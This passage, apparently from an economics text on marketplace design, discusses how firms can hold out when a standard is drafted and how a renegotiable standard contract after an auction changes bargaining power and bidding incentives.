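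Firms can also be stubborn earlier, when the standard is being drafted. In the message-format example, the party that gets its preferred format earns 5 and the other earns 3, so a large firm could gain by visibly refusing to support any other format. Such refusals would have less influence if the marketplace operator drafted the terms without negotiating with individual users, though it might still have to accommodate a firm its market depends on.

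A more flexible design makes the standard contract binding after the auction but lets the two sides change it if both agree. At a price of 66, the delivery firm gains 34 from the standard contract. Adding the exit clause and van reports would create another 35 for the two sides to divide. If the sensor company's agent insists on 28 of that, the delivery firm still gains 41 in total, and if the talks fail, it keeps its 34. A stubborn agent can therefore threaten only the extra gain. But a supplier that expects to earn 28 after the auction will bid below its cost to win, so bidding honestly is no longer a dominant strategy.
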